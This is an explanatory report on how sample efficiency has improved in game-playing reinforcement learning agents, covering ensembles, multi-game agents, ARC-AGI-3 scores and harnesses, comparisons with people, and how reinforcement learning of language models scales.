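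The ensemble study by Feigenbaum and colleagues is the clearest recent test of what more compute can achieve. They gave BBF about five times as many parameters in two ways. One version widens its single network from 39 million parameters to about 210 million. The other, MeanQ-BBF, uses five separate networks of the original size and averages their estimates of each action's value.

Averaging helps because a network trained on little play makes random errors, and an agent that picks the highest estimate will often pick an action it has overrated. If the five networks make different errors, the average is more accurate than any one of them. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore gave each network its own store of past play and had each choose separately which parts to train on.

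| Version | IQM | Training time in GPU-hours, relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|
| BBF | 84% | 1 |
| One wider network | 72% | 14.0 |
| Five networks, averaged | 96% | 8.1 |

The wider network used the most compute and did worst, probably because it overfitted. The compute an ensemble needs grows faster than its number of networks. Each of the five networks learns from the average estimate of all five, so calculating the targets for one training step takes 25 passes, compared with one for BBF.

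The ensemble's gain is also modest. MeanQ-BBF scored higher than BBF in 14 games, lower in 11 and the same in Boxing. The mean across games, calculated from the average score for each game, rises from 197% to 200%, and the median from 73% to 76%. The study doesn't show how much play the ensemble saves, since it compares scores at 100,000 steps rather than the number of steps needed to reach a given score.

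More updates may improve BBF with less extra compute than the ensemble needs. Going from 2 updates per step to 8 takes about four times the compute, and BBF's published IQM at 8 updates is 105%. The gain is larger than the ensemble's for half the extra compute, although the two figures come from separate experiments. The two methods might also work together, and Feigenbaum and colleagues expect MeanQ-BBF to improve with more updates.

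### Constant-factor and slope gains

A doubling time describes how quickly agents come to need less practice to reach one fixed score. To predict how much practice they will need to reach a much harder standard, a forecaster also has to know whether the improvement is the same at every level of play.

Suppose an agent fails in half its attempts at a task after 1,000 steps of practice, and its failure rate is inversely proportional to experience to the power 0.3. Cutting failures tenfold then takes 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,150, times as much experience. Now suppose researchers find two improvements. The first, a constant-factor gain, divides the experience needed to reach any given failure rate by 10. The second, a slope gain, makes no difference at 1,000 steps but raises the exponent to 0.4, so that cutting failures tenfold takes 10^(1/0.4), or about 316, times as much experience.

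| Failure rate | Original agent | Constant-factor gain of 10 | Slope gain, from 0.3 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 5% | 2.15 million | 215,000 | 316,000 |
| 0.5% | 4.64 billion | 464 million | 100 million |

At a failure rate of 50%, the slope gain looks worthless. At 5% it reduces the play needed by a factor of 6.8, which is still less than the constant-factor gain, and at 0.5% by a factor of 46. Someone who tested both agents only at 5% would see two improvements of similar size and couldn't tell which would matter more at a lower failure rate.

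To tell a constant-factor gain from a change in the exponent, a researcher has to compare how many steps the old and new agents need at several levels of play. The gain is a constant factor if the ratio stays the same, but the exponent has probably changed if the ratio grows with the level.

The papers that introduced EfficientZero, BBF and EfficientZero V2 don't show which kind of gain these agents made. Their headline results compare scores at a single small budget, and the papers don't fit an exponent relating performance to experience. Human-normalized scores would also be a poor basis for fitting one, for the reasons that led Hilton and colleagues to measure performance in compute instead.

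The indirect evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues report that the gap in scores between EfficientZero V2 and other agents narrows as the amount of play increases. This seems to count against a slope gain, but the gap would also shrink if all the agents were approaching the best possible score, even if V2 still needed only a tenth as many steps to reach each score.

A gain can also disappear with more play. Schwarzer and colleagues let SPR, SR-SPR and BBF play ten times longer than Atari 100k allows, without changing their settings. SR-SPR began well ahead of SPR, but both stagnated and the advantage had faded by 1 million steps. BBF stayed ahead of both, and at 1 million steps it matched Rainbow's performance at 20 million. SR-SPR's improvement over SPR was therefore neither a constant-factor nor a slope gain over this range, and a test that stopped at 100,000 steps would not have shown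 this.

Dorner's doubling times are another clue, although Dorner doesn't use them for this purpose. If most progress came from slope gains, sample efficiency should double faster at higher scores. For agents given exact positions and speeds, it does in all five tasks. For example, the doubling time for making a one-legged body hop falls from 24 months at the lower score to 8 at the higher one. In Atari, doubling times instead rise from 10 or 11 months at the two lowest score levels to 15 and 18 at the two highest.

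This is weak evidence either way. Each series starts when an agent first reaches the score, which happens later for higher scores, so the doubling times cover different periods as well as different scores. The first agent to reach a high score may also have needed an unusually large amount of play, which would make the progress that follows look fast.

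## One agent for many games, and for games it has never seen

The agents in the Atari 100k table learn each game from scratch, so nothing they learn in Breakout helps them in Pong. A person who has played one game with a ball and a paddle needs little practice at the next. An agent that could also reuse what it had learned might need far less play for each new game, even without a better way of learning from scratch.

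### Interference and transfer

When one network learns several games, training on each game adjusts the same parameters. If the update that would improve play in Pong raises a parameter by 3 units and the update for Seaquest lowers it by 5, training on both games lowers it by 2. This helps in Seaquest and hurts in Pong. Researchers call this a gradient conflict. A game with large prediction errors produces large updates, so it can dominate the network's training.

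Transfer occurs when training on one game helps a network learn another. For example, a network that has learned to follow a moving object in one game may need fewer environment steps to learn a second. Researchers can measure transfer by comparing how many steps a pretrained network and an untrained one need to reach the same score in a new game. If the pretrained network needs more, its earlier training slowed its learning.

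### Networks trained on recordings

The first networks to play dozens of games well learned mainly from other players' experience. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on recordings of DQN agents learning 41 Atari games, about 4 billion steps in total. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and it predicts the next action from a sequence of recent screens, actions and rewards. Because the recordings include DQN's poor early play, the network also learns to predict how much reward will follow, and during play it favours actions associated with a high total reward.

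This network reached an interquartile mean of 126% of the human level with 200 million parameters. Versions with 10 million and 40 million parameters did worse. Lee and colleagues also kept five games out of the training data. After further training on a small amount of data from these games, pretrained networks generally did better than networks that had not been pretrained, so some of what they had learned transferred to the new games.

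Gato, which Reed and colleagues at DeepMind described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), covered a wider range of tasks. It had 1.2 billion parameters and learned 604 tasks by imitation, including playing Atari games, stacking blocks with a robot arm and captioning images. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of them. Larger versions did better after training on the same amount of data. Pretraining helped with several new tasks but not with the Atari game Boxing, perhaps because its screens look unlike the rest of the training data.

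*Mixture-of-World Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks trained on a fixed set of recordings can't improve by playing. The recordings also have to be made, which for the Atari network took DQN agents around 100 million steps per game.

DeepMind's AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), gathered its own training experience in a simulated three-dimensional world. A program generates an enormous variety of tasks in this world, each with its own goal and rules about what happens when objects touch. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. Its parameters stay fixed after training, so everything it learns about a new task is in that memory.

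AdA adapted to new handmade tasks within minutes, about as fast as people did. It adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a larger, more varied pool of training tasks. But it had first trained for billions of steps. The new tasks also took place in the same simulated world as the training tasks, so the results don't show that AdA could adapt quickly to an unfamiliar game.

### One planning agent for 26 games

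Planning agents have an extra difficulty with many games because one learned model has to predict them all. Zhang and colleagues trained STORM, an agent that practises inside its model, on all 26 Atari 100k games together. They reconstructed the screens it had imagined 16 steps ahead, which were less accurate than their own agent's and mixed up some of the games.

The Mixture-of-World Models agent shares only part of its network among all the games. During a short warm-up phase, it groups games whose updates change the parameters in similar directions, and each group gets its own network for processing screens. For each game, the agent also picks a few specialist networks, called experts, from a common pool to help predict what happens next. A final network shared by all games combines the experts' predictions. The choice of experts depends on the game, not the individual screen, so each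 expert trains on whole stretches of play. Training also gives less weight to games with large errors.

A single copy of this agent averaged a human-normalized score of 110.4% on Atari 100k. STORM averaged 114.2% with 26 separate networks, which together have twice as many parameters. The new agent therefore avoided most of the interference. There is no sign of a net benefit from transfer, though, since the shared network drew on 26 times as much play as each separate one and still did slightly worse. Both averages are well below the 225% that BBF reached with separate networks. The agent also uses a learned code to identify each game, so it can't play a new game without first learning a code for it.

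Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar solution for a MuZero-family agent in *One Model for All Tasks*. They found that training on many tasks caused gradient conflicts and gradually made the network less able to learn. Of the designs they tried, a mixture of experts worked best. They report that their agent, ScaleZero, performs about as well as separately trained agents at playing Atari games, controlling simulated bodies and playing text adventures. Adding small trainable modules as it progressed on the tasks also reduced the amount of play it needed.

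In these two studies, the main benefit of sharing one network across games was that it took fewer parameters. Kim's models of Atari games suggest that size matters too, because once a shared model was big enough to fit its data, enlarging it further helped in every game.

### Starting from a model that has read about games

Another approach starts with a network that already has broad knowledge of the world. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, uses the language model Gemini. SIMA 2 takes in the screen of a three-dimensional game and follows instructions using a virtual keyboard and mouse. Google DeepMind reports that it completes about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and can follow instructions in games it hadn't trained on. In a new game, Gemini can also suggest tasks and judge the results, so SIMA 2 can practise without human demonstrations.

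ByteDance's Game-TARS, also from 2025, learned from more than 500 billion tokens (pieces of text or images), including recorded play. It uses only keyboard and mouse actions, so it needs no separate list of moves for each game. The Game-TARS paper reports that the agent succeeded about twice as often as earlier agents on Minecraft tasks and played almost as well as first-time human players in unfamiliar browser games.

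Both sets of results come from the developers. It's also hard to say how unfamiliar a commercial game is to a network trained on the internet, because the training data may include guides, forum posts and videos that explain how to win a game the agent has never played.

### New levels of a familiar game

Games with program-generated levels allow a cleaner test, because the researcher knows which levels the agent has seen. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on a limited set of levels from each Procgen game and tested it on new ones. Planning, a larger variety of training levels, and self-supervised training of the kind EfficientZero uses all helped. With all three, MuZero achieved the best results at the time on new Procgen levels and needed less play than other agents.

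The same combination didn't reliably help with new tasks. Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm learns tasks such as opening a drawer and then faces new ones. Skill at the old tasks may be of little use because each new task has a different aim, whereas a new Procgen level changes the layout but keeps the rules and the aim.

Later work has made the importance of variety clearer. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, pretrained a model on recordings of up to 20 games and then let it learn five others. Its errors on the new games fell steadily as they added games to the pretraining. Adding more than two recordings per game helped little. For a fixed amount of data, using more games was generally better than using more recordings of each.

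### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 goes further, with puzzle games whose rules and goals are both new. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click any cell of the grid. The game changes only when the agent acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from the others and from existing video games.

A game has several levels, and the first is usually an easy introduction. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the agent takes, the squared ratio and its cap give a score of

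$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula this way, following the official scorer. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 limit before squaring, which would allow scores up to 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. An agent reaches that maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and using even fewer doesn't raise its score.

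Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the agent finishes the first *k* of *n* levels, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Suppose an agent finishes three of five levels and takes twice as many actions as people on each. Each of those three levels scores 25%, and together they have 6/15 of the total weight, so the game scores 10%. If the agent took only as many actions as people, it would score 40%, the most it can get for those three levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

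The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it on their first try at the game, so people who gave up on the level don't affect it. Ten people attempted each game, and the designers accepted a game if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

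### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. These scores come from 55 games that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the internet. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the same set, depending on the harness (the software that connects the model to the game).

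ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. The Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, keeps the notes a model writes from one move to the next but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its models to keep the hidden reasoning as well, and it condenses the record when it gets too long.

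| Astra's reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost per game, Standard | Cost per game, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |

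When its reasoning is preserved, Astra scores almost as well at the lowest setting as at the highest, and every run costs less. When the reasoning isn't preserved, the model has to work out again anything it didn't write down. Across the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, preserving the reasoning cut token use by 49%.

OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long records tripled its scores. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted such settings as fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark, but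 not to general features available to every customer.

The Standard score is the better one to compare with the 0.50% from March, because the 99.9% reflects a better memory as well as a better model. Even so, the launch scores probably understated what models could do. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed using other games from the public set. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

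Scores have little room left to rise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists perfect scores, including a reported 100.0% for a system called Tycho. But these are for the 25 public games, which are easier and which developers can study in advance.

### How much of the result is learning on the spot?

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a model has understood a game's rules, it usually needs about as many actions as people do, although ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

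Astra's notes suggest that it builds something like the learned model of a planning agent, but in symbols. It made up a shorthand for the game and used it to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps to take next. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote its own simulators and search programs, which let it search many possible moves without acting in the game. For a maze game, it began with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. The people who set the baseline had no such tools, so this test isn't a fair comparison with them.

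Even without code, Astra does a lot of reasoning that the score doesn't count. Its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, far more than ARC Prize paid its human testers, who got about $13 per game they attempted and a $5 bonus for each one they completed.

Some of the early difficulty may have come from the format. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible with short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer actions than the model. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reading the grid isn't the main obstacle, since models can win on the original grids with the right handmade strategy. Neither result settles the question, because the text versions lost some of the spatial logic and a handmade strategy can help a model both read the grid and plan its moves.

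Another worry is that newer models may have been trained on similar games. Developers can generate millions of puzzles in the style of a benchmark and train on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Gemini 3 referred to the colours the benchmark uses for certain numbers, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. ARC-AGI-3's private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes it harder to train on similar games but doesn't rule it out.

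ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite end, unlike most real work.

### How many examples does a small model need?

We can't tell where Astra's fast learning comes from because its training is too large and too private. Onoda and colleagues studied the same question with WARC, a network of only 35 million parameters whose training data they controlled. WARC predicts the next screen from the last three screens and actions. They pretrained it on recordings of people playing some of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, then tested it on games it hadn't seen.

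After each action in a new game, WARC compares its prediction with the real screen and makes 20 training updates, using a mixture of the latest actions, older ones and rotated copies. Predicting that nothing will change gets 98.8% of the cells right, so Onoda and colleagues identified 69 rules in 20 games, such as a tile that rotates whatever lands on it, and scored only the cells that each rule changed. Each time a rule operates counts as one exposure to it. A rule counts as learned once WARC's accuracy on those cells reaches 80% and stays there.

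| Model | Accuracy on changed cells | Rules learned |
|---|---|---|
| WARC | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC without pretraining | 35.0% | 49% |
| WARC without updates during play | 18.4% | 14% |
| Looking up similar past moves | 32.9% | 23% |
| DreamerV3, pretrained and updated | 25.9% | 9% |

WARC learned about four in five of the rules, half of them within about 80 exposures. Agents such as DreamerV3 usually learn a model of a game from 10,000 to 100 million steps. The comparison is loose because the games WARC predicts are simple and orderly, and because an exposure isn't the same as a step, since one step can trigger several rules or none.

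Pretraining on other games mainly taught WARC to learn new rules quickly. Before its first exposure to a rule, its accuracy was only 3.7%, but over the next four exposures it averaged 41.9%, compared with about 14% for a version without pretraining. It could also apply rules in new situations. After seeing a piece move up once, for example, it correctly predicted the first move to the left. But it also generalized too freely, and often predicted that a piece would pass through a wall the first time the wall blocked it.

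Learning from eighty exposures is still slow by human standards. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, people need fewer than five actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. WARC also learned from recordings in which a person had already chosen which actions to try.

When Onoda and colleagues used WARC to guide an agent's exploration of the public games, the agent's score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. Replacing WARC with a perfect predictor raised the score only to 1.39. The agent chose actions that it expected to lead to new screens and didn't try to work out the aim of the game. An agent like this would therefore still fail at most of ARC-AGI-3 even if it learned the rules faster.

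### Comparing agents with people

Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that their agents, trained from scratch, needed about 10,000 times as much play as a person in StarPilot, and 100 to 1,000 times as much in Dota 2. If a person took 20 minutes to reach a certain level in StarPilot, an agent would need around 139 days of play at the same speed.

Hilton and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, because the network starts without a person's general knowledge. A person who opens StarPilot sees a spaceship under fire and knows at once to shoot back and dodge. The agent has to discover from the score alone that some coloured shapes are dangerous. This may also help explain why the factor is smaller in Dota 2. People need hundreds of hours to play Dota 2 well, so general knowledge probably saves them a smaller share of the practice.

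*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) gives some idea of how much this knowledge helps. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues changed the graphics of a very simple platform game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like what they were. The game worked as before, but the time people needed to finish it rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. This roughly tenfold increase came from removing familiar appearances alone, since the players still knew what a game was and that it probably had a goal.

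The reported figures range from agents that need 10,000 times as much play as people to one that needs half as many actions as people, but they don't belong on one trend line. StarPilot tests an untrained network on aiming and dodging, while ARC-AGI-3 tests a heavily trained one on puzzles without time pressure. EfficientZero, which does most of its practice inside its learned model, falls somewhere in between.

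### Counting prior experience

To compare people and agents fairly, we have to decide whether to count experience from before the game. At 15 steps per second, the usual rate in Atari, the StarPilot player needed 18,000 steps, assuming 20 minutes of practice, while the agent needed 180 million. But a 20-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has had about 117,000 waking hours, or 6.3 billion steps at the same rate. If we count those, the person has 35 times as much experience as the agent.

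That total is also misleading, because very little of those 20 years was useful practice for shooting spaceships. Evolution also gives a newborn's brain structure that a network of random numbers lacks, and nobody knows how to convert that structure into steps.

Pretrained models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a language model trains on 10 trillion tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 57,000 years to read it all. If the model then solves an unfamiliar puzzle in half as many actions as a person, it has learned quickly within the game, but it had already read far more text than the person.

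If a network will go on to learn many games, it makes sense to divide its pretraining among them. If pretraining takes *P* steps and each of *m* new games then takes *n* steps, the total experience per game is

$$\frac{P}{m} + n$$

Suppose pretraining takes 1 billion steps and reduces the practice needed for a new game from 10 million steps to 100,000. For a single new game, pretraining and practice together take about 100 times as many steps as learning from scratch. Pretraining breaks even after about 101 games, and after 10,000 games the average, including pretraining, is 200,000 steps per game.

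Estimating how soon an existing agent could handle a new task requires only *n*, but estimating how much experience it takes to create such an agent also requires *P*. In either case, *n* means little if the pretraining data included close copies of the new game. Onoda and colleagues could rule this out because they knew which games WARC had seen and could train a second copy without them. Outside researchers can't run the same check on Astra without access to its training data.

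## Reinforcement learning of language models compared with game agents

The systems that now do best on broad tests are language models pretrained on text and then improved by reinforcement learning. Results from Atari or Hex are therefore relevant to forecasts of AI arrival dates only to the extent that they also hold for this kind of training. Since 2025, several teams have measured how it scales, mostly on mathematics problems.

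### Attempt, check, reinforce

The usual training task is a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question with a known answer or a coding exercise with tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, each a long passage of reasoning followed by an answer. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

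In GRPO, the most common method, an attempt's weight in the update depends on how it compares with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

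Each token the model writes is an action, so a token is the closest match to an environment step. But the reward arrives only once per attempt, and researchers often count experience in attempts. A maths question has no separate game to run, so almost all the compute used to generate experience goes to running the model. Sample efficiency and compute efficiency are much closer together here than in Atari, where they can differ enormously. Model size means the same as before, except that the developer has already chosen it and spent the compute on pretraining.

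The reinforcement learning loop for language models contains no tree search. The closest equivalent to a game agent's search during play is the model's reasoning before it answers, which lets a trained model use more computation on harder questions. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) describes this as a new dimension for scaling. It notes that a ChatGPT answer without reasoning cost less than a penny, so developers had plenty of room to use more compute per answer. During training, making many attempts at one problem also partly serves the purpose of search, because it can produce a rare success for the model to learn from.

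### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which training methods keep improving with compute. They worked mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 maths problems, of which they held back 1,000 for testing. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test attempts that were right:

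$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the score before training, *C* is compute, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 25% and has a ceiling of 65%, a *C*_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and a *B* of 1. It reaches 45% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 61.4% after 50,000 and 64.6% after 500,000. The first tenfold increase in compute adds about 16 points, and the second adds about 3.

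Khatri and colleagues tested the curve on a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted it to the first half of the run and got a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same half gave a ceiling of 100%. That ceiling dropped to 74% when they left out more of the early data, so the power law was also unstable.

They then asked which choices raise the ceiling and which only get the model there sooner.

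| Choice | Main effect |
|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling, from 52% to 61% |
| Formula for the update (the loss) | Ceiling |
| More problems per batch | Ceiling, with slower early progress |
| Longer attempts, 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Ceiling, with slower early progress |
| Larger model | Ceiling and speed |
| Generating new attempts without waiting for each update to finish | Speed |
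| How to average the loss and scale the weights | Speed |
| Which problems to repeat | Speed, though dropping mastered problems also raised the ceiling in one test |

The precision of the arithmetic matters because one program generates the attempts and another trains on them. Small rounding differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in the two programs, and the update depends on the ratio between those probabilities. The choice of loss matters partly because the older formula stops the model learning from a token once its probability has moved too far, whereas the one Khatri and colleagues chose only limits the token's influence.

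The division between ceiling and speed isn't absolute. When the team reversed one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The precise arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in this test, although it still helped a larger one. Ceilings also varied by up to 1.5 points between repeated runs, so the team treats gaps of less than 2 points as noise.

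The larger model, a mixture of experts that uses 17 billion parameters at a time, surpassed the smaller model's final performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This fraction excludes pretraining compute for both models.

### Larger models learn faster, up to a point

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied size more systematically, using models of the Qwen2.5 family from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a power law without a ceiling:

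$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

*L* is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, *X* is either training compute or the amount of training data, and *N* is the number of parameters. The exponent *k* grows with model size, which earlier sections called a slope gain, but it has a limit. A model with 4*N*₀ parameters has 80% of the maximum exponent, and doubling its size raises that only to 89%.

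In the experiments, the improvement in *k* slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. With little compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because it could train for more steps with the same compute. The same formula fitted the Llama 3 family of models, though with lower scores.

The fits by Tan and colleagues and by Khatri and colleagues could both be right over the range they cover, though they seem to disagree about the ceiling. The middle of an S-shaped curve looks straight on logarithmic scales, and Tan and colleagues describe a nearly constant learning rate during the rapid rise in performance. Their best model got only about 59% of the test problems right, so their results don't extend far enough to rule out a ceiling.

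### How many attempts per problem

A developer with a budget of a million attempts has to decide how to divide them. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) expresses the budget as the number of problems per batch, times the attempts per problem, times the number of updates. With 32 problems per batch, 2²⁰ attempts (about a million) allow 4,096 updates at 8 attempts per problem, or 64 updates at 512 attempts per problem.

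In experiments totalling about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. On problems the model could already solve 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at around 512 attempts. On hard problems, it levelled off sooner, because extra attempts at a problem the model never solves are wasted.

The extra attempts mostly make the model more reliable on easy problems, where it more often gets all four test attempts right. On hard problems, they mostly increase the number it solves at least once in four attempts.

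This result is a little surprising, because if every problem had its own parameters, in theory more updates would help more than more attempts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference between problems, which also affects networks learning several games. The model could solve some problems at the start but almost never by the end, because learning others had pushed it away from the right answer. Progress was more even with more attempts per problem. Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they tested only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed.

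### New skills or better use of old ones

Performance may level off below 100% because reinforcement learning mainly selects among methods the model learned in pretraining. To test this, researchers let the model try each problem many times before and after reinforcement learning. If the training only makes existing methods more likely, the original model should solve as many problems as the trained one when given enough attempts.

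Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, allowing 1,024 attempts per problem. Most often, the trained model did better on its first attempt but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than the original. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised both the first-attempt score, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts, from 34% to 51%.

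Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct methods the model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. The original model might have found these methods with more tries, since 16 answers is a small sample.

Reinforcement learning seems mostly to narrow a language model's choice of methods, and sometimes to make very rare ones usable. Both effects depend heavily on pretraining, which EfficientZero and the Hex agents didn't have.

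### Ord's case that the returns are poor

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gives language models little improvement per unit of compute, and that most of its benefit comes from letting them reason for longer. He had argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that longer reasoning explained most recent progress. In one of his examples, training improved a model's answers somewhat at a fixed length, but improved them much more by enabling the model to benefit from answers about 30 times as long. Longer answers, like search during play, require more compute each time the model is used.

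Ord bases his estimate on two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more reasoning, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. The second line is about half as steep, so Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for the model o3 shows a rise from 26% to 88% with a similar increase in training compute. The figures in the two training charts imply factors of about 4,300 and 7,400, so 10,000 is somewhat high, but the difference doesn't change his argument much.

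If 10,000 times more training improves results as much as 100 times more reasoning, then ten times more training improves them as much as about three times more reasoning. Ord finds the same ratio when he compares o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. To get the same score, o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3.

Tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute were worthwhile at first because they added little to total training compute. Khatri and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The larger reinforcement learning's share already is, the more the next tenfold increase adds to the total.

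| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute before | After a tenfold increase | Total grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that every row brings the same benefit. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached the third row by July 2025.

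Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning would match a step from one GPT generation to the next, which used to require about 100 times more pretraining. He takes this to be worth 1,000 times more reasoning, citing Jones among others, and squares that to get 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. But Jones found that in Hex, ten times the training was worth 15 times the search, so 100 times the training would be worth 225 times the search, not 1,000. Squaring 225 gives about 50,000, roughly a twentieth of Ord's figure, though a developer whose reinforcement learning already uses as much compute as pretraining couldn't increase it by either factor.

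### Replies and later evidence

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The first point is clearly right, because the main curves come from one company and one mathematics competition, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. A rise in score from 20% to 40% also may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 60% to 80%. This is less of a problem for Ord, because the o3 training chart and the reasoning chart cover almost the same range of scores.

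If the cost of a given ability fell threefold each year, a model whose answers cost 30 times as much as its predecessor's would fall to the predecessor's original price in about three years. But a developer trying to reach a new level of ability has to pay the high price first, so falling costs don't fully answer Ord's argument.

The training recipe can also change. Ord's factor of 10,000 describes particular models that OpenAI trained in a particular way. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling by 9 points by changing the arithmetic. When they started from a larger model, they needed a sixth of the compute to match the smaller model's final performance. But their curve flattens near the ceiling, so for a fixed recipe and model, the returns eventually become even worse than on Ord's straight line.

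It's also hard to separate the gains from training and from longer reasoning. The original model couldn't make good use of a 30-times-longer answer, so what the longer answer achieves is partly due to training. But Ord's way of counting is right for estimating the cost of using a model.

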